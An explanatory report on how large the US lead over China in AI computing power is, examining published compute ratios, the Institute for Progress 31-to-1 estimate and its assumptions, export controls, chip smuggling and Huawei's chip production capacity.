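# How large is the US lead over China in AI computing power?

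## What a compute lead is and how it is counted

The United States has more computing power, or *compute*, for artificial intelligence (AI) than China. Analysts usually measure compute by the specialised chips that supply it. No public register lists these chips, so they estimate the totals from chipmakers' accounts, factory capacity, smuggling cases and lists of data centres. They tend to give the result as a compute ratio, which is US compute divided by Chinese compute. The ratios published between early 2025 and late 2026 range from about 3 to 1, in a count of chips that ignores their speed, to about 50 to 1. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty, especially about smuggled and rented chips, but much of it comes from analysts counting different things under the same name.

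Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. People who argue over those restrictions often debate how much of the US lead in computing power the rules preserve, and how much new sales would reduce it.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous quantities. AI chips are processors for that arithmetic. One example is the B300, the 2025 flagship of Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips. It contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that calculate, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The HBM sits next to the dies, holds the model and its input, and passes both to the dies at great speed. A chip therefore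 has two speeds, how quickly it calculates and how quickly it moves data to and from memory, and the second is called its memory bandwidth.

Whether calculation speed or memory matters more depends on the job. Calculation speed usually limits training, the process that sets a model's numbers by running it over vast amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer queries or do tasks, and it has two stages, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In the short first stage, the chip processes the user's query, and calculation speed is again the bottleneck. In the second, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

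Frontier AI needs very many chips because no single chip could finish the work in a useful time. A job that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would occupy one chip for 25,000 years. Developers therefore wire chips together into clusters. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, reports that these clusters grew from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. Clustering also lets a country with weaker chips compensate by using more of them. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of the Ascend 910C, the leading chip of the Chinese company Huawei, and that the larger cluster would have a higher electricity bill and be harder to engineer.

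The training run that produces a released model uses only a minority of this compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated the share of research and development compute spending that went to these final runs at three companies. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

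AI companies need compute for inference, or running their models, as well as for research and development. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. Analysts therefore care about a country's total compute and not just its largest cluster. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes a feedback loop in which more chips lead to better products, and revenue from those products buys more chips.

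### The units

The basic measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. This speed depends on the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. The common formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes a chip faster but its arithmetic less accurate. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

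US export rules combine a chip's speed and precision into one number, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its predecessor, the A100, has a TPP of about 5,000.

To add up different kinds of chips, most analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The Institute for Progress prefers the B300-equivalent (B300e), but it has changed how it calculates the unit. Its October 2025 analysis compared chips by TPP, which makes one B300 worth about 3.8 H100s. In December it switched to speed at FP8, which lowers that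 to about 2.5.

All of these units measure peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory, but nobody has a better common unit yet. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet it is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. An H100e total therefore understates what China can do with its H20s. It may also overstate the performance of China's own chips, because peak figures come from manufacturers' specifications, and ChinaTalk treats it as an open question whether Huawei's chips and software match theirs.

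### The choices behind a ratio

An analyst can compare stocks, meaning all the compute in existence at a date, or flows, meaning what each country adds in a period such as a year. China's stock includes chips that its companies bought lawfully before the rules tightened. A comparison of new production excludes those chips, so the flow ratio is higher. The October analysis from the Institute for Progress gives the US a fivefold advantage in existing AI supercomputers and a 31-fold advantage in the chips of 2026 if none reach China. The date of a comparison matters almost as much as the choice between stocks and flows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, and at that pace a year-old ratio is out of date. Even "in existence" is a little vague, since weeks or months can pass between a chip's delivery and its first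 use in a data centre.

Counts also differ in which chips they include. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only the large clusters that could be found, and puts about 75% of their performance in the US and about 15% in China in March 2025. Because its coverage is thin, the paper cautions that one trend in its data, a rise in China's share to 40% in early 2022, may not be real. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, while ChinaTalk adds about 450,000 H100e for them. Some counts don't convert chips to a common unit. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the US and 4.6 million in China for the end of 2025, about 3 to 1. But 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were to be H20s or a similar model, and at the H20's speed those amount to fewer than 300,000 H100e. CSIS itself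 notes that the gap in compute is larger than the gap in chips.

Deciding which country to count a chip toward is harder, because the chip may sit in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by a company from a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts chips by location, with the caveat that location does not determine who owns a chip or who can use it. Epoch AI's database counts them by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from American companies, so the compute they rent counts toward the US total whether it is assigned by owner or by user.

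China's total depends heavily on whether compute is counted by location or by use. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, of which roughly a million is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. Excluding that million cuts China's total by more than a third, which raises any ratio with that total as the denominator by more than half. The biggest unknown in this part of the estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Its chips count as Malaysian by location, Chinese by use, and American by ownership to the extent that Oracle owns them.

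The size of the lead also depends on what counts as "US". The Institute for Progress uses "US chips" to mean American-designed chips, nearly all of which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes in Taiwan. It assumes that US buyers get 75% of the chips not sold to China and that buyers in partner countries get the other 25%. Its estimate of 31 to 1 covers the US alone. Including the partner countries' share, the same inputs give about 41 to 1.

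A hypothetical example with two countries, A and B, shows how much these choices can change the ratio. All chips are identical, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. Companies in A own 1,100 chips and rent 100 of them to companies in B, which own 100 chips of their own. A's companies bought 600 of their chips this year, and B's companies bought 30 of theirs.

- Count every existing chip by who uses it, and A has 1,000 against B's 200: 5 to 1.
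- Count this year's purchases by who owns them, and it is 600 against 30: 20 to 1.
- Count every existing chip by who owns it, and it is 1,100 against 100: 11 to 1.

All of these are correct, and a headline could call any of them "A's compute lead".

### Countries or companies

National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. CSIS argues that the contest depends on whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single developer to match the best American one. It judged that China probably could for now, with enough chips to equal the largest US training clusters of the time, at about 100,000 chips, and perhaps to keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. The gap between leading companies can be much smaller than the gap between countries because national compute is divided among many companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's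 working AI compute at the end of 2025. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the US has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading US developer has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

RAND accepts that China can build competitive models but argues that total compute still matters, because it determines how many AI systems a country can put to work, how many leading developers it can support and how many research ideas those developers can try. Similarly, a manufacturer with few production lines can make one flagship product, but it can't make many products, make them cheaply or supply a large market.

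The spending figures from Denain and Wu somewhat weaken CSIS's argument. If final runs are a small part of research compute, a developer that can match a rival's largest run may still lack the chips for the experiments that make the run worth doing. A follower might need fewer experiments, since it can learn from the leader what works. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found them at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the question remains open. CSIS also limits its claim to the near term. It expects training a single frontier model to take millions of chips by 2030, and doubts that a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would be enough at that scale. The company ratio is therefore more useful for judging who can train the best model next year, while the national ratio is more useful for judging how much AI each economy can run.

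### The export rules up to April 2025

US export rules affect the estimates because they determine which chips China could buy lawfully, and when. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued export limits on advanced computing chips, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. The 2022 limits covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and in their links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. RAND calls this a specification error in the rule and says it enabled the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models came close to American ones in early 2025.

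The October 2023 revision closed that gap. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it replaced the link-speed test with tests of total performance, performance density (TPP relative to the chip's area) and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence. One of the new thresholds was a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of 1.6 or more, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which makes its TPP 2,368. The rules didn't limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 a lot of it.

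H20 sales ran until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for them too. Washington later said it would grant such licences. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's figures, estimates that Chinese buyers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by then, after buying about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year those were legal. Estimates differ even for these legal sales by a listed company. CSIS puts the number of A800s and H800s that went to China at 790,000, more than three times ChinaTalk's total for the two chips.

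### The published ratios

The table lists the main published figures. Dan Wang, a writer on China, gives "roughly seven times" in *America and China* (2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution publication Freedom Frequency, without giving a method. Pilz and Khan published three ratios in December 2026. RAND has two figures because the shares in its chart, 77% for the US and 12% for China, give a ratio of 6.4 to 1, while the ratio in its text is roughly 10 to 1.

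| Source | Date | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | March 2025 | Performance of known large clusters, by location | about 5 |
| RAND | May 2025 | Total national compute | 6.4 (chart), about 10 (text) |
| CSIS | Projection for end of 2025 | Number of chips, whatever their speed | about 3 |
| Institute for Progress | October 2025 | Chips made in 2026, by TPP, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 31 |
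| Institute for Progress | December 2025 | The same, by speed at FP8 or FP4 | 21–49 |
| Parrack, for Forethought | October 2026 | National compute | about 9 |
| Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | National "compute capacity" | about 7 |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | US and Chinese compute, in three versions | 8.1, 10 and 11 |

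## Counting each year's new chips: the 31-to-1 estimate

The 31-to-1 ratio comes from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) published in October 2025. The US government was then considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the B300's speed at about half its price. To show what such sales would change, IFP calculated how much new compute each country would gain in 2026 if China got no American chips at all, whether by buying or by smuggling them. The calculation is a single division, with all chips in B300e by TPP:

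US-designed chips made in 2026 × share that goes to US buyers ÷ Chinese chips made in 2026

= 6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

IFP had to estimate all three inputs.

### Where the inputs come from

The estimate starts with Nvidia because it supplies most US-designed AI compute. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, according to Epoch AI, so IFP estimated them from its revenue. In the first half of its fiscal year, from February to July 2025, Nvidia took in $68.0 billion for data-centre computing hardware, about 75% of its total revenue. Analysts expected total revenue of $206.6 billion for the full year. At the same share, data-centre computing hardware would bring in $154.7 billion.

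Converting dollars into a number of chips requires assumptions about which models were sold and at what price. About 80% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025 were reportedly Blackwells, the generation that includes the B300, and IFP treated the other 20% as H100s. It averaged three Blackwell models to get a typical TPP of 42,667 and a typical price of $45,796. At that price and mix, $154.7 billion buys 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s. A B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so the typical Blackwell counts as 0.71 B300e and an H100 as 0.26. Nvidia's 2025 total is therefore 2.31 million B300e.

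Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel also design AI chips. IFP estimated their output from packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a chip's processor dies and memory on a common base. Virtually all US AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, and Nvidia was due to use 63% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. If the other designers get as much TPP from each unit of packaging as Nvidia does, Nvidia's chips account for 63% of total TPP. Dividing Nvidia's 2.31 million B300e by 0.63 gives 3.67 million B300e for all US designers.

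For 2026, IFP estimated Nvidia's production from the projected growth in the installed stock of Nvidia chips. That stock was 1.02 million B300e at the end of 2024, and the chips added in 2025 raised it to 3.34 million. IFP assumed it would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, a rate from Epoch AI's data on past Nvidia production, to 7.68 million. The increase of 4.34 million is Nvidia's projected production for the year. Dividing by 63% again gives 6.89 million for all US designers.

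The Chinese figure starts from two forecasts for Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected 62,000 B300e in 2026, and Bloomberg expected 160,000. IFP multiplied their average, 111,000, by 1.5 to account for China's other chip designers, which the research firm Bernstein had estimated together added half of Huawei's volume in 2025. The result is 167,000.

### How much each assumption matters

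The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest of IFP's calculation as it is.

| Input | IFP's value | Alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 111,000 B300e | 62,000 | 56 |
| | | 160,000 | 22 |
| Output of other Chinese makers | half of Huawei's | equal to Huawei's | 23 |
| Growth of Nvidia's stock in 2026 | 2.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 40 |
| | | 3.3-fold | 55 |
| Nvidia's sales in 2025 | a mix of models | all B300s | 37 |
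| US buyers' share of the chips | 75% | 65% | 27 |
| | | 88% | 36 |
| Nvidia's share of US-designed compute | 63% | 67.5% | 29 |
| | | 76% | 26 |

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half from its 2025 level because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two thirds. The average of the two forecasts is an outcome that neither predicted. Both forecasts depend on models of factory capacity, since Huawei's output isn't public.

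Still, it is hard to find a Chinese production figure that brings the ratio near 5 or 10 to 1. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a deliberately generous assumption that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026. Even then, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. With that 4%, IFP's formula gives a ratio of about 20 to 1.

On the American side, the input that matters most is the growth of the stock of Nvidia chips, and IFP's value looks low. By IFP's figures, US designers made 923,000 B300e in 2024 and four times as much in 2025, but its forecast for 2026 is less than double the 2025 figure. The same figures show the stock of Nvidia chips growing 3.3-fold in 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the capacity of all major designers' chips had also grown about 3.3-fold a year since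 2022. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If IFP had extended that trend, its headline ratio would have been between 40 to 1 and 74 to 1.

The chip mix may also make the American total a little low. IFP's typical Blackwell gives equal weight to the B300 and two slower models, but the B300 was bringing in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The B300 also offers more TPP per dollar. The table's "all B300s" row is an upper limit, since Nvidia sold many other chips earlier in 2025. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to production, because a company can make chips in one quarter and book the sale in another. In its work on chip components, Epoch AI corrects for this by adjusting for changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories.

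A more basic problem with the 75% share is that IFP applies it to chips that do not go to China, but the total in the dataset it cites, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, includes China's 15%. Without China, the US has 75 of the remaining 85 points, or 88%. The share could also be lower if data-centre building in the Gulf or Asia outpaces American building, so the table includes 65%.

The packaging shortcut is fairly accurate. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100e: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Nvidia's share of the American total is 67.5%, close to IFP's 63%. However, those figures are based on 8-bit speed, and the B300 scores better by TPP. If every Nvidia chip were a B300 and the other designers gained nothing from the switch to TPP, Nvidia's share would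 rise to 76%. That is the largest error the shortcut could have on these shipments, and it would lower the ratio only to 26.

Errors in several inputs can add up. Combining the table's highest Huawei figure with the lowest US share and the highest Nvidia share gives about 15 to 1. Combining the lowest Huawei figure with 3.3-fold growth and an 88% share gives about 116 to 1. Neither combination is likely, but the spread is a reason to read 31 as "a few tens". The ratio also depends on the performance measure, as IFP's December 2025 update showed.

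### One year's additions against everything in place

Even if every input were right, the 31-to-1 ratio would cover only the chips added in 2026. IFP's numbers give a rough estimate of how a year at that rate would change the total. Scaling up Nvidia's stock of 3.34 million B300e by the packaging share and multiplying by 75% gives the US about 4.0 million at the end of 2025. If the fivefold lead in AI supercomputers, which IFP takes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, held for all AI chips at that point, China would have 0.8 million. During 2026 the US would add 5.2 million and China 0.17 million, for totals of about 9.1 million and 0.96 million.

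That is 9.5 to 1. A full year of 31-to-1 additions, with no exports and no smuggling, would roughly double the lead in existing compute. The overall ratio would approach 31 only after several such years. The result falls among the national ratios that writers gave in late 2026, such as Parrack's 9 and the 7 in Freedom Frequency. That agreement is weak evidence for any of them, because the starting ratio covers only known large clusters and American chips did reach China.

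### How the figure was quoted

IFP's summary says that the US would "obtain" 31 times more computing power than China, which is correct for a year's additions. But the sentence introducing that figure is about the country's "total AI compute advantage", so a reader could easily mistake 31 to 1 for the size of that advantage.

Within days, the press took the estimate as a measure of the US lead in total computing power. Reuters' *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* (2025) opened by saying that the American edge could shrink from 30 to 1 to nothing within a year. Further down, the story said that without exports the US "would have" 30 times China's computing power. It mentioned only in its description of the worst scenario that the comparison was of computing power gained in 2026. In that scenario, China gains slightly more than the US during the year, but the US would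 still lead in total computing power because of China's existing deficit.

The Reuters story also tied the 30-to-1 ratio to an export ban without mentioning smuggling. The ratio holds only if enforcement stops smuggling completely, which IFP associated with measures such as those in the proposed Chip Security Act. In IFP's separate scenarios where smugglers get around the ban, the ratio falls to about 11 if they take 4% of US chip production.

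In Congress, witnesses cited IFP's production figures instead of the ratio. Miller (2025), a historian of the chip industry, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that China's capacity to make advanced chips would be under 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027, according to median estimates that IFP had collected. That estimate covers only production, but the next sentence described China as "having access to only 5% of the world’s AI compute". Access also includes the American chips that China bought legally, smuggled or rents abroad, so a country's share of production can be far below its share of usable compute.

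David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, was more careful. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei would probably produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. He compared IFP's figure of 6.89 million B300e with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. That is a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1, well above IFP's own 31 to 1. The comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers and counts every US-designed chip as American, including the quarter that IFP assigned to buyers in partner countries. It is a fair comparison of the two countries' chip industries, but it doesn't measure how much compute each country received.

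Feith testified in June 2026, when the forecast was eight months old. He also told the senators about large-scale smuggling and changes in export policy, which were evidence that the conditions behind the 31-to-1 figure no longer held.

### Whether the conditions and the forecast held

The US government dropped the no-exports condition in December 2025, when it announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule for licensing these sales, which Institute for Progress (2026) estimated could permit up to one million chips. According to Feith, China had received no H200s as of April. By March, Nvidia had moved some of its TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips, for which it had firm American orders.

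The no-smuggling condition failed more clearly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. By comparison, The Decoder put the power needs of all the AI chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 count at just over 10 gigawatts. The 1.5 gigawatts did not all arrive in 2026, but China's own production is so small that even a modest flow of smuggled chips changes the ratio a great deal. In its 4% smuggling scenario, IFP assumed 276,000 B300e of smuggled chips, which is more than its entire forecast for Chinese factories.

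Feith told the senators that for months a gap in US rules apparently also let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell servers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Commerce Department issued guidance against this on 31 May 2026. IFP's formula would count the chips in those servers among the 25% going to partner countries, even though Chinese companies owned them.

The production forecast needs a separate check, because it could be right even if the conditions failed. Chipmakers report revenue rather than B300e, so any check is indirect. The 2025 starting point seems sound. IFP's method implies that about 5.3 million B300e of US-designed chips existed at the end of 2025. That is about 13 million H100e if chips are compared at 8 bits, or 20 million if they are compared by TPP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the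 world total at more than 15 million H100e.

For 2026, chipmakers mostly reported that they couldn't make enough chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), collected their statements up to early May. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. TSMC had reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of the same packaging process that IFP used to estimate the industry's size. Memory was also short, and the chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, said the shortage could last until 2030.

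These limits slowed growth but did not stop it. CNAS still estimated that AI compute production was more than tripling each year, and much slower growth would meet IFP's forecast. In the last quarter of 2025, the four American companies in Voronoi's chart shipped 4.4 million H100e, a pace of 17.5 million a year. IFP's forecast of 6.89 million B300e equals between 17 and 26 million H100e at 8-bit speed, depending on how many of the chips are B300s. The companies could reach the low end of that range without growing further. To reach the high end, they would need to average about 50% above their late-2025 pace, which they would do if shipments doubled over the course of 2026. US production therefore probably matched IFP's forecast and may well have exceeded it.

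The Chinese half of the forecast is harder to check because the evidence conflicts. Huawei's 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 amounts to about 139,000 B300e a year by TPP, which is above the average that IFP used and nearer to Bloomberg's forecast. But IFP's own later estimate was lower. In a March 2026 paper, it wrote that a million exported chips, nearly all of them H200s, would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this implies Chinese production of roughly 250,000 H100e. IFP's October figure of 167,000 B300e was equivalent to about 630,000 H100e.

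Applying IFP's formula to shipments from late 2025, with the same 75% share and 1.5 multiplier, gives a ratio of about 17 to 1 at 8-bit speed. For the ratio to reach 31 to 1 in 2026, American output would have had to grow by nearly twice the factor that Chinese output did. That is plausible if Huawei stagnated and unlikely if it grew as Bloomberg expected. The ratio of American to Chinese chip production was probably in the tens in 2026, but the ratio of new compute each country obtained was almost certainly not 31 to 1, because that estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

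## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Analysts estimate its output from how much silicon Chinese factories can process, how many of the resulting dies work, and how much memory is available for them. Huawei's shipments are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce because it built many of its chips from dies and memory obtained abroad.

### From wafers to finished chips

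A chip factory prints many copies of a processor die at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. Huawei's main Chinese supplier of dies is SMIC, whose most advanced processes are in the 7-nanometre class. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, and TSMC was due to start making 2-nanometre chips in 2025. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. A packaging company then joins the working dies to their HBM, and some of these packages also fail. Whichever part runs out first limits the number of finished chips.

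The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's production, and it takes eight stacks of HBM. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size. In their baseline forecast, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, expected Ascend chips to take at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. Suppose that 12.5% of the dies work and that 80% of packages survive, which is the packaging rate Epoch AI uses. A year of production then gives:

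20,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 12.5% = 2.4 million working dies

2.4 million dies ÷ 2 per chip × 80% = 960,000 finished chips

That is about 190,000 B300e by TPP. The table repeats the calculation for other yields and adds the memory that each would require.

| Yield | Working dies | Finished 910Cs | HBM stacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 million | 384,000 | 3.8 million |
| 12.5% | 2.4 million | 960,000 | 9.6 million |
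| 20% | 3.8 million | 1.5 million | 15.4 million |
| 50% | 9.6 million | 3.8 million | 38.4 million |

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce only about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. So even at a 5% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce more dies than CXMT could supply with memory.

Yield falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. About 18% of 910C dies would work. The Ascend 950, the 2026 model, uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and about 35% of those would work. More of them also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give about 50 working dies, compared with 14 for the 910C. Epoch AI thinks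 this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, even though the 950 has a lower peak speed than the 910C.

### What Huawei produced in 2025

The Institute for Progress collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the US Commerce Department. They ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300e. The lowest is based on the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips and assumes all of them were 910Cs. The highest is from SemiAnalysis, which estimated 805,000 Ascends, made up of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 of the slower 910B. Bloomberg's estimate was 95,000 B300e.

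A mix-up over dates may have made the disagreement look larger than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations says SemiAnalysis estimated that a memory shortage would limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But Patel and colleagues gave almost the same range, 250,000 to 300,000, for the number of chips that CXMT's memory could support in 2026.

The higher estimates now look more accurate. Epoch AI's 2026 study puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips. However, Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for other parts of its model, so its estimate may not be independent of SemiAnalysis's. Even an output of 146,000 B300e would be only 4% of what IFP estimated US designers produced that year.

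### Dies from Taiwan and memory from Korea

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that TSMC officially made the dies for the Chinese firm Sophgo. TSMC has since stopped supplying Sophgo and says it followed the rules.

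This stock of TSMC dies could have covered all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so those chips contain at most about 2.2 million dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei needed at most 2.8 million. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC supplied some of the dies, which is consistent with these figures. But in October 2025 IFP noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and concluded that China might not yet have made such chips in volume.

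The memory came mostly from Samsung. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Including earlier shipments and stacks from other suppliers, China had about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and had enough left at the start of 2026 for 280,000 more 910Cs.

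The 2025 figures are reasonable estimates of how many chips Huawei added to China's total that year, but they are of little use for estimating how many it could add in 2027, after these stocks run out.

### Wafer capacity and the memory bottleneck

IFP also compared the factories directly, and estimated that in 2025 the US and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for wafers at 7 nanometres or better, after adjusting for transistor density. To adjust for yield as well, IFP assumed 12.5% for Ascend chips, the midpoint of the 5% to 20% range given by two reports. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips it assumed 60%, the bottom of a likely range of 60% to 80%. This 4.8-fold difference in yield raises the advantage to between 170 and 180 times.

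The yield adjustment is the weakest step. Blablová and Rahman cite yields below 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC, both at 7 nanometres. If SMIC's yield were just below 50%, the advantage would be about 65 times. The density adjustment may also be out of date, because IFP assumed 89 million transistors per square millimetre for all of SMIC's advanced production, while Epoch AI puts SMIC's newest process at 113 million. The comparison also includes processors for phones and computers, which both companies make in their advanced factories.

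Patel and colleagues looked at the same factories and concluded that SMIC had capacity to spare. They conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC gave most of this capacity to phone processors because their smaller dies made better business sense. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for SMIC's dies. Without foreign memory, they expected Huawei to make about 300,000.

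The two analyses are compatible, because China's wafer capacity is tiny next to TSMC's but still far more than it has the memory to match. Patel and colleagues also point to the 2025 trade talks, where Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on wafers.

IFP calculated the memory gap for 2026 from two forecasts. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected 30 billion gigabits of HBM shipments worldwide, and SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2.2 million stacks. At 24 gigabytes each, those stacks hold 0.42 billion gigabits, so the rest of the world would make 70 times as much. In 2025 the ratio was about 3,090, because CXMT made almost no HBM. Much of the rest of the world's HBM comes from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, though IFP describes the gap as an American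 advantage.

### How Huawei got past the forecast for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million chips, rather than a drop to 300,000. This matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. The table breaks the estimate down by memory supply. The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion to H100e and totals about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000.

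| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Patel and colleagues were nearly right about how many chips Chinese HBM could support, but wrong about the total because half of Huawei's chips probably don't use HBM. They had judged slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei instead split inference between two versions of the same processor. The 950PR processes the query, and the 950DT, which has faster memory, generates the answer.

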